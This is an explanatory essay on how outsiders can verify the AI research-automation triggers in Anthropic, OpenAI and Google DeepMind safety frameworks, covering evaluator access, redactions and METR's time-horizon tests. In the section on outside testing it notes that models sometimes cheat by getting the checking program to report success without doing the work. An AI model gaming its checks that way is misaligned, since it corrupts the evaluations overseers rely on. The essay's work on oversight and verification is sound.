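# Checking AI research-automation triggers from outside: capability-based and usage-based thresholds compared

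## What are the two kinds of trigger, and what does checking them from outside mean?

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version came out in September 2023, and version 3.3 took effect in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have frameworks too. The dangers covered by Anthropic's policy include help with making chemical or biological weapons and, less obviously, AI that speeds up AI research.

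Faster research hurts nobody by itself, so this needs some explaining. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a feedback loop. AI systems improve the software behind the next AI systems, which then make further improvements, and copies of an automated researcher can work in parallel, around the clock, for as long as there are chips to run them on. If the loop speeds up progress, dangerous abilities may arrive before the defenses against them. Safety work is especially likely to lag, because it's harder to measure whether a model is safe than whether it scores well. Laws and retraining schemes will probably keep to their old pace. And inside the company, fewer people may understand how the models came about, just as the pile of AI-written work to review gets bigger. (Chan and colleagues don't conclude that all this adds up to harm. Faster progress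 brings benefits forward as well, and a shortage of computing power could dampen the whole effect.)

A research-automation trigger is the part of a safety framework that ties a duty to a given amount of research automation or acceleration. For instance, Anthropic's policy in early February 2026 required that, if a model passed the research threshold, the company describe the most pressing risks of that model pursuing its own goals and how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic decided that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

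So the company that the trigger would burden also judged, on partly subjective grounds, that the trigger had not fired. It may well have been right. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, the company's published assessment of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it relied partly on later evidence and thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. The problem is that outsiders can't confirm even a correct judgment from what the developer shows them, and how serious this is depends on which kind of trigger the developer has written.

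### Could, or did

A capability-based trigger fires when a model could produce a specified speedup or do a specified kind of research work, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A usage-based trigger fires when AI use has actually produced a specified speedup at the developer.

Larkfield, an invented developer, has 400 researchers. Its new model would double the speed of research if everyone used it well, so the model's potential speedup is a factor of two. But the model arrived a month ago, the security team has approved it for only one project, and 20 people use it. Even if those 20 do twice the work, Larkfield's 400 researchers produce the work of 420, a realized speedup of about 5%. If Larkfield has promised to tighten security at a twofold speedup, a capability-based trigger has already fired, but a usage-based trigger is far from firing.

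Both answers are defensible. There is a case for acting on ability alone, because the other 380 researchers could get their approval next week, and anyone who stole the model wouldn't be bound by Larkfield's approval process. But the danger that Chan and colleagues describe comes from research actually going faster, and an idle model doesn't speed up research.

If both triggers are set at the same factor and applied to the same models, the capability-based one should fire first or at the same time, because nobody can get more out of a model than it is capable of. But test results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning used to bring out a model's full ability, and a developer's own staff may have had months to learn techniques that an evaluator hasn't. So in practice, a usage-based trigger could fire while outside test scores are still low.

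Conversely, an ability that nobody uses does not show up in the records. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines full automation of AI research by a thought experiment that no company is going to run: if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra expects that the first AI systems just barely able to carry research forward alone will be hard to spot, because at that point no one would bother to hand the research over to them.

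### Three meanings of "twice as fast"

Much of the confusion about these triggers comes from one phrase doing duty for three quantities.

*Time saved on a task* is the simplest measure. For example, an engineer might fix a bug in two hours when it used to take ten. *Labor uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers across everything they do, including meetings and waiting for experiments to finish. *Rate of capability progress* is how fast the developer's models improve compared with an earlier period. People often measure it by the slope of a capabilities index, a single score fitted from a model's results on many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's own figures. If the trend line bends at the model Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, making it 1.86 times as steep.

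A large gain in one of these can come with only a small gain in the next. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that a jump in code output is not the same as uplift for researchers, though colleagues at METR disagree with parts of Kwa's modeling. One example in the discussion of that argument is a team that can now try many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. If half of a job isn't coding and nothing can replace that half, even instant coding would at most double the output.

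Labor uplift also doesn't translate reliably into capability progress, because progress depends on computing power too. A developer that buys a great many chips may see its slope steepen with no help from AI. A usage-based trigger depends on a realized speedup, which is by definition caused by AI, so a steeper slope is evidence of one only after someone has subtracted the share due to chips, hiring and luck.

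Even careful people can confuse faster progress in AI capabilities with higher researcher productivity. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that its language about AI doubling the rate of progress could mean a doubling of either aggregate AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, the company clarified that it meant capabilities. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. The estimate behind the story, as Lorica (2026) describes it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, was about how quickly models improve on well-defined tasks, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the engineers work twice as fast.

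### What checking involves

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "verification" for the activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For a trigger, the claim is that it has fired, or that it hasn't. External verifiability is then the degree to which someone independent of the developer can establish which, and it breaks down into four questions:

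1. Can an outsider get the evidence?
2. Can the outsider reproduce the result?
3. Did anyone fix the standard beforehand?
4. Would the outsider notice if the developer reported selectively, or falsely?

Outside checks often stall because the checkers can't get the evidence. Anthropic's case in its February risk report rested on internal sources: a set of AI research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, readers of the public report got only summaries. Anthropic has good reason to withhold some details. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive.

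An evaluator with access to the model can check a capability-based trigger by running the test again, although Chan and colleagues warn that the score may shift with the task setup and the software around the model. A usage-based trigger that measures realized speedup cannot be checked this way, because nobody can rerun Larkfield's last quarter without the AI. The most an outsider can do is redo the analysis from the same records, which would reveal arithmetic errors but not flaws in the records themselves.

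A measurement can show whether a trigger has been met only if there is a standard to compare it with. Anthropic has published figures on contributor productivity and on the role of AI in its development work, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it has proposed no values at which such figures would trigger limits. A threshold can also be too loosely defined to decide a close case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. Even with the private version and a good deal of other non-public data, the evaluators concluded only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

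Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, outsiders most need far more concrete evidence, published so that other scientists can judge it for themselves. This seems right about safety claims in general. A research-automation trigger is somewhat easier to verify, since a developer can at least attach a number to it, though the confusion over "doubling" suggests that much work remains even then.

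A company can report selectively without lying. In the February survey summary, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative response. The August report is a subtler case, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In public, Anthropic put the speedup of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it had written that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both statements can be honest, but someone who saw only the public one couldn't have known how close the call was.

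Outright concealment is much harder to catch. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. In an audit of a few weeks, with access to the model and a few documents, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues loosely price such an audit at $300,000 to $600,000. Months of work with internal records and staff interviews, at perhaps a million dollars or more, can expose cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud or a training run the company never disclosed. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and as of January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

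### How close the outsider gets

The answers to all four questions depend on what the developer lets the outsider see. In practice there are four rungs:

1. **A public model.** Anyone can test it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, did this in November for abilities that bear on AI research.
2. **An unreleased model.** The developer gives an evaluator model access, meaning permission to run tests, before release or with safeguards removed. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model came out, and found that the tasks couldn't put an upper bound on what the model was able to do.
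3. **Internal data.** The evaluator sees the developer's records. For its study of Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR had internal scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.
4. **Employee-like access.** The evaluator works inside the company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company describes evaluators who watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. A team from METR began to get access of this kind in October 2026.

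An evaluator can stand on the third rung with only part of the second. During the internal-data study, for example, METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Some reviews fall between rungs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report, which is the developer's own account of its data.

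An evaluator's access is also separate from its freedom to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues had the lowest access of the METR teams that worked on the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review, but it asked for no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on far more access, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence that the METR team had found most informative. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up its veto over publication for the six METR staff now inside the company. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A higher level of access therefore gives the evaluator more evidence,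 but everyone else may have to take the verdict on trust.

### The claim to test

One simple reading of the triggers and rungs together is that outsiders can test potential speedup, because they need only the model, while only the developer knows the realized speedup, because only the developer has the records. Chan and colleagues divide their proposed metrics in much the same way. They treat tests of ability as leading indicators of whether AI *could* automate research, and use measures such as staff surveys, researchers' time and the split of computing power to gauge how far it *has*.

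Both halves are open to doubt. Chan and colleagues caution that benchmark scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is, and a test that can't find the upper limit of a model's ability can't rule out that a capability-based trigger has fired. They also think third parties could use public sources to estimate some of the quantities relevant to realized speedup, such as researcher headcount and the distribution of compute. The word "knows" may also be too strong. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain what to make of it.

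## What evidence do the developers' own thresholds call for?

Anthropic and OpenAI each combine capability-based and usage-based triggers in a single threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists its thresholds in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The threshold for automated research has one clause about what models could do and another about how fast progress is going. An outsider might be able to check one clause but not the other, so it makes sense to assess them separately. Anthropic's threshold gets the most space here because the company has rewritten it four times since October 2024.

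### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, for systems that can significantly advance AI development. In the same revision, it stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it would argue case by case that each model was still far enough from the threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons, but the change means outsiders can't know in advance which result would count as a crossing. In July 2026, Anthropic still could not give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests.

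In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. This is about as testable as a capability-based trigger can be, because an evaluator with access to the model can give it a junior researcher's tasks and count how many it completes. Someone still has to choose tasks that represent the job. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay under the existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

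The upper level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the growth of effective training compute. Effective compute is the raw computing power that goes into a model multiplied by the gains from better methods. Anthropic would consider the level reached if it "observed or projected" that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow in one year by as much as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from more efficient algorithms and 3 from improvements after the main training run. Over two years, that is 35 × 35, or a little over 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

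Anyone can check the multiplication, but the factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in that estimate. With a factor of 2, the threshold would drop to about 550. The numerical test also left out what had caused the growth. Under a literal reading, a large enough purchase of chips could have met it with no help from AI.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, replaced the two levels with a single working test of whether a model "could compress" two years of progress, at the field's average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one. The word "could" makes this a capability-based trigger. However, Anthropic no longer gave a unit for progress, and no evaluator can run a test in which a model does two years of the field's work in one.

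In April, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" refers to aggregate capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in one year, as much as in two normal years.

This is a far higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If, in Anthropic's example, computing power keeps growing threefold and AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, then algorithms have to improve 27-fold in the year (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of improvement. Tripling research labor won't achieve that, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and experimental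 compute matter equally. In that model, if compute stays fixed, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a threefold speedup takes nine times the labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times after some months, once researchers have used up the easier discoveries. These numbers are very uncertain, but the threshold could require twice the labor under one reading of "doubling" and about ten times under the other.

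For an outside checker, the April update significantly changed the policy because it changed the kind of evidence needed, although Anthropic said that the substance had not significantly changed. In February, the threshold depended on what a model could do. From April, Anthropic would also consider it met if the company observed or expected a doubled rate of progress that plausibly came from automated research. Checking an observed rate requires the company's records.

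The July version made this acceleration clause harder to meet. In April, Anthropic compared the current rate of progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added that the current rate must also be double the fastest rate the company sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. Suppose the models at Larkfield, the invented developer, have improved by 12 index points a year since before AI contributed to research. Chips then run short, and the rate would fall to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 12. Larkfield meets the April test because 12 is more than double 5, but it fails the July test, which requires a rate of 24.

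Anthropic gave a case like this as its reason for the change. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same pace. For the same reason, it replaced a requirement that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration with one that this "seems likely". The reasoning is fair, but AI now accounts for more than half of Larkfield's progress, and Larkfield still hasn't triggered its acceleration clause.

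### What Anthropic's current clauses require

Anthropic's threshold can now be met in either of two ways. One, which might be called the substitution clause, applies if Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This clause concerns what the models could do, so access to them helps an evaluator but isn't enough. The evaluator also needs to know what work the staff do, what they cost, and what it costs Anthropic to run the model at the scale needed to replace them.

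It's easier to show that the substitution clause hasn't been triggered than that it has. Finding one essential research task that the model can't do, even with good elicitation, would be enough to show that it hasn't. Success on any number of tasks wouldn't prove that the model can do the rest, and Anthropic is very unlikely to withdraw its researchers to test whether the model can replace them.

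The acceleration clause has two conditions, and both must hold. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which aggregate AI capabilities improve, by both of the comparisons in the Larkfield example. To check the observed rate, an outsider would need dated scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and enough older scores to establish the baseline.

The second condition is that the doubling must be plausibly "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. To check this, an outsider needs records of hiring, compute and AI use, and a way to estimate from them how much each factor contributed to the doubling. Only the two conditions together amount to a usage-based trigger.

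### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI rates a model High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. "Impact" could mean potential or realized speedup, but in practice OpenAI treats it as potential and relies on tests of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that OpenAI placed below High, lists five such tests. In one, the model must debug 41 real failures from OpenAI's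 research experiments, and in another it must write fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware. The other three cover small-scale training, further training of existing models, and machine-learning competitions.

An outsider could rebuild something like the last three, but would need OpenAI's cooperation to repeat the tests on its experiments and hardware. Even a perfect repeat would leave a gap between the test and the definition, because there's no obvious way to tell how many debugged experiments equal the help of a mid-career engineer. A more direct test would give the model to some researchers and withhold it from others, then compare both groups' output with that of researchers who have a human assistant. That would be slow and expensive, and the model might be out of date by the time the test finished.

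The Critical level still pairs a leading indicator with a lagging one, and meeting either is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which concerns what the model could do. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024. This indicator is usage-based because the model must have caused the improvement. An outsider could try to track it through release dates, but a company can finish a model long before releasing it, so the outsider would need the company's internal dates.

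*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that both indicators are too permissive and points out that Anthropic chose a factor of two where OpenAI chose five. OpenAI's factor does seem more permissive, but the two aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's applies to the time it takes to produce a new generation of model and Anthropic's to the pace at which aggregate capabilities advance.

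OpenAI's definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels. Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

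The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included a level that could be triggered by either capability or usage. It covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than its historical rate. An evaluator could start with tests to check the capability condition, "can", but would need Google's records to check whether the model "has been used" this way. Another level covered a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so the 2025 wording may not be the current rule.

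| Clause | Kind of speedup | Evidence that would settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Potential | Trials across the whole range of research work; staff and running costs | Passing some tasks doesn't prove ability at all of them |
| Anthropic, July 2026: double the earlier rate of progress, observed | Realized, if AI is the cause | Dated scores for released and unreleased models | No fixed unit, and one baseline is an estimate |
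| Anthropic, July 2026: double the earlier rate of progress, expected | A forecast of realized speedup | Internal forecasts and the data behind them | Honest forecasters can disagree |
| Anthropic, July 2026: doubling plausibly due to automated research | Realized | Records of compute, hiring and AI use | "Plausible" and "substantially" have no numbers |
| OpenAI, High: like a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Potential, as OpenAI applies it | Ability tests, or a trial with and without the model | Test scores don't convert into assistants |
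| OpenAI, Critical, leading: superhuman research-scientist agent | Potential | Long research projects, judged against top scientists | Few fair comparisons exist at that length |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging: a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Realized | Completion dates and scores of successive models; evidence of cause | "Generation" and "several months" are vague |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development | Either | Tests for "can", records for "has been" | "Substantially" has no number |
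| Google DeepMind, February 2025: could automate any AI research team at Google | Potential | Trials on the teams' real work; cost data | Only Google knows the full range of that work |

### Where a checker gets stuck

The baseline is a problem even when everyone has the same data. OpenAI's is fixed at the year 2024, but Anthropic's is the fastest extended progress it saw "in the absence of significant AI contributions", so someone has to decide when the contributions became significant. If Anthropic chooses a later date, the baseline may include some faster, partly AI-assisted progress, which would raise the threshold. The company also decides what counts as a model generation, and it needs at least three of them.

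The rate that Anthropic would expect today without AI is even harder to check, because no record of it exists and an outsider can only redo the estimate. But the current rate has to be double both baselines, so an outsider with good historical scores could sometimes show that it falls short without estimating the hypothetical baseline. Confirming that the current rate is high enough requires both baselines.

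The unit of progress matters just as much. Anthropic refers to aggregate capabilities without committing to a particular index. Its worked example uses effective compute, but according to Cotra, the METR study of Anthropic reported its main measurement on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of index points, the slope doubles on both measures together. If that number varies, one measure could show a doubling when the other does not. OpenAI's unit is a generation, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or given any way to equate one release with another.

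Anthropic has a good reason to include "expect" in its threshold, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for an observed doubling will start late. OpenAI's lagging indicator has this weakness, since several months of very fast progress must pass before it is met. But the word "expect" makes a negative answer almost impossible to confirm from outside. An evaluator might establish that progress has not doubled and still not know whether people at the company expect it to. This distinction mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of expected future models, days after Cotra had argued that the observed speedup already appeared to meet it.

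"Plausible" is a deliberately low standard of proof. Anthropic only has to show that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. This makes the threshold more cautious, because uncertainty about the cause counts in favor of firing. But suppose Larkfield's progress doubles in a year when it also buys twice as many chips and its staff report large gains from AI. One reviewer might think it plausible that AI did a substantial part of the work, and another might credit the chips. More data might not settle the disagreement, because they may differ on how large a share is substantial.

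Because these terms are so loose, a lot depends on who interprets them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also makes the judgment calls on what the policy means.

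There is some evidence that this arrangement puts pressure on the answer. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the Anthropic employee who led the February rewrite, the old upper threshold implied protecting the models against state-backed attackers. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that threshold within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to be ready in time short of pausing development or doing something with a similar effect, and felt that the company's risk assessment was under "distortive pressures". Anthropic partly addressed this in the new policy by making the consequences less rigid. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This should make it easier for the company to admit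 that a threshold has been crossed, but the admission also commits it to less.

External review would help, and Anthropic must complete a full one if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. Review isn't mandatory when the company concludes that a model falls below the threshold, even though outsiders have more reason to doubt that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review in other cases, and Anthropic has invited some voluntarily, including METR's. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

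*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls OpenAI's threshold self-certified and notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. It proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body judges that its models have reached a time horizon of two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, in this case 50%. The proposal would fix the unit, the number and the judge, and it needs no baseline. It would also measure how long a task a model can finish rather than how much research speeds up. Someone would first have to build harder tasks, because METR's hardest ones failed to put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's time horizon in June.

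## What can an evaluator with access to a model establish?

An evaluator who can run a model can show that it is able to do certain things. Developers mostly need to show that a model is still below a threshold, and tests are much worse at showing that. METR's time-horizon tests are a good example because METR has published its method in detail.

### How an outside test works

The evaluator starts by choosing tasks. METR uses two collections of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of short software tasks. They cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. This lets METR score about a thousand attempts automatically, but the tasks leave out a lot of research work, such as deciding which experiment is worth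 running.

METR then measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

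These people start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so METR suggests reading "two hours" as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

The next step is elicitation, in which METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results of its actions. METR picks a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then scores the model on separate tasks, to avoid tuning the setup to the tasks being scored. The model gets six independent runs at each scored task, with a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

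A computer does most of the scoring, but models sometimes cheat, for instance by getting the checking program to report a success when they haven't done the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of this in the runs, and several people review the suspicious ones. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens. All this could in theory take about a day, but things break, and it takes at least a week or two.

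Finally, the evaluator has to compare the result with a threshold, which has no standard method. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the trend in capabilities to assess the risks of the next six months of development. It looked ahead because automated research could become dangerous before a model is public. This approach works well while models are far below the threshold and progress is steady, but extrapolation can't rule out a sudden jump.

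### Computing a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human completion time. The fitted curve can be written like this:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The regression finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

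Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1. The model's chance of success is then 80% on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task, so its 80% horizon is two hours and its 50% horizon is eight. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would want a much higher success rate, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

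An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon succeeds on about half of such tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating one task six times therefore adds much less information than trying six different tasks.

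The time horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. A METR researcher reports in a note (METR, 2026) that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The measure may not work at all for some sets of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded, although pay should be a decent proxy for hours of work.

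Even within software, equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that they are. For an AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, and difficulty climbs steadily only after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

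The human times introduce further error. METR leaves out failed human attempts and treats the resulting average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but none tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias it too. So METR's data are a fairly good guide to how fast horizons are growing, but only a rough guide to how long they are, which is what a threshold set at a fixed task length would depend on.

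### Where the tasks ran out

The regression needs failures as well as successes. If a model passed every task, the fit would keep improving as h increased, so the data would set no upper limit on h.

METR had trouble measuring the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It estimated about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long the very long ones take people. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative.

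In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. If a model passed three of five such tasks, by a standard calculation its true success rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

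Sixteen hours was probably well short of what the model could do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates 87 hours by extrapolating from the roughly 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6. It also mentions that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks in Anthropic's own tests that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. But the 87 hours is an extrapolation, and three tasks are an even smaller sample than five. An outsider could reasonably have believed that the horizon was two working days or two working weeks.

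When estimates depend so heavily on so few tasks, technical choices can affect the results. METR (2026) found a mistake in its regularization, the part of the method that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

The obvious solution is to add harder tasks, which METR did in January 2026 when it introduced an expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It also moved its testing to Inspect, an evaluation framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Its new estimates for 14 older models generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring about the method. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models pass almost everything in it.

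The tests can still show how models at the top of the scale fail. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do. METR could not say how much more it was capable of, but saw that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the kind of mistakes the model made, with support from past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

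### METR's November update

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published new results for public models on a set of tasks that included many longer ones and some that call for judgment. They concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

AI models have improved very quickly on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year. METR's original work on time horizons found a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

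At the newer pace, models' time horizons would grow from one working week to two working months in three doublings, or just under 11 months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that OpenAI halt at the two-month horizon. If METR's horizons are too long or too short by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date when models reach two months would shift by about four months either way. Four months is a long time for a company to be past a safety threshold, even if an error of that size may be tolerable in a forecast.

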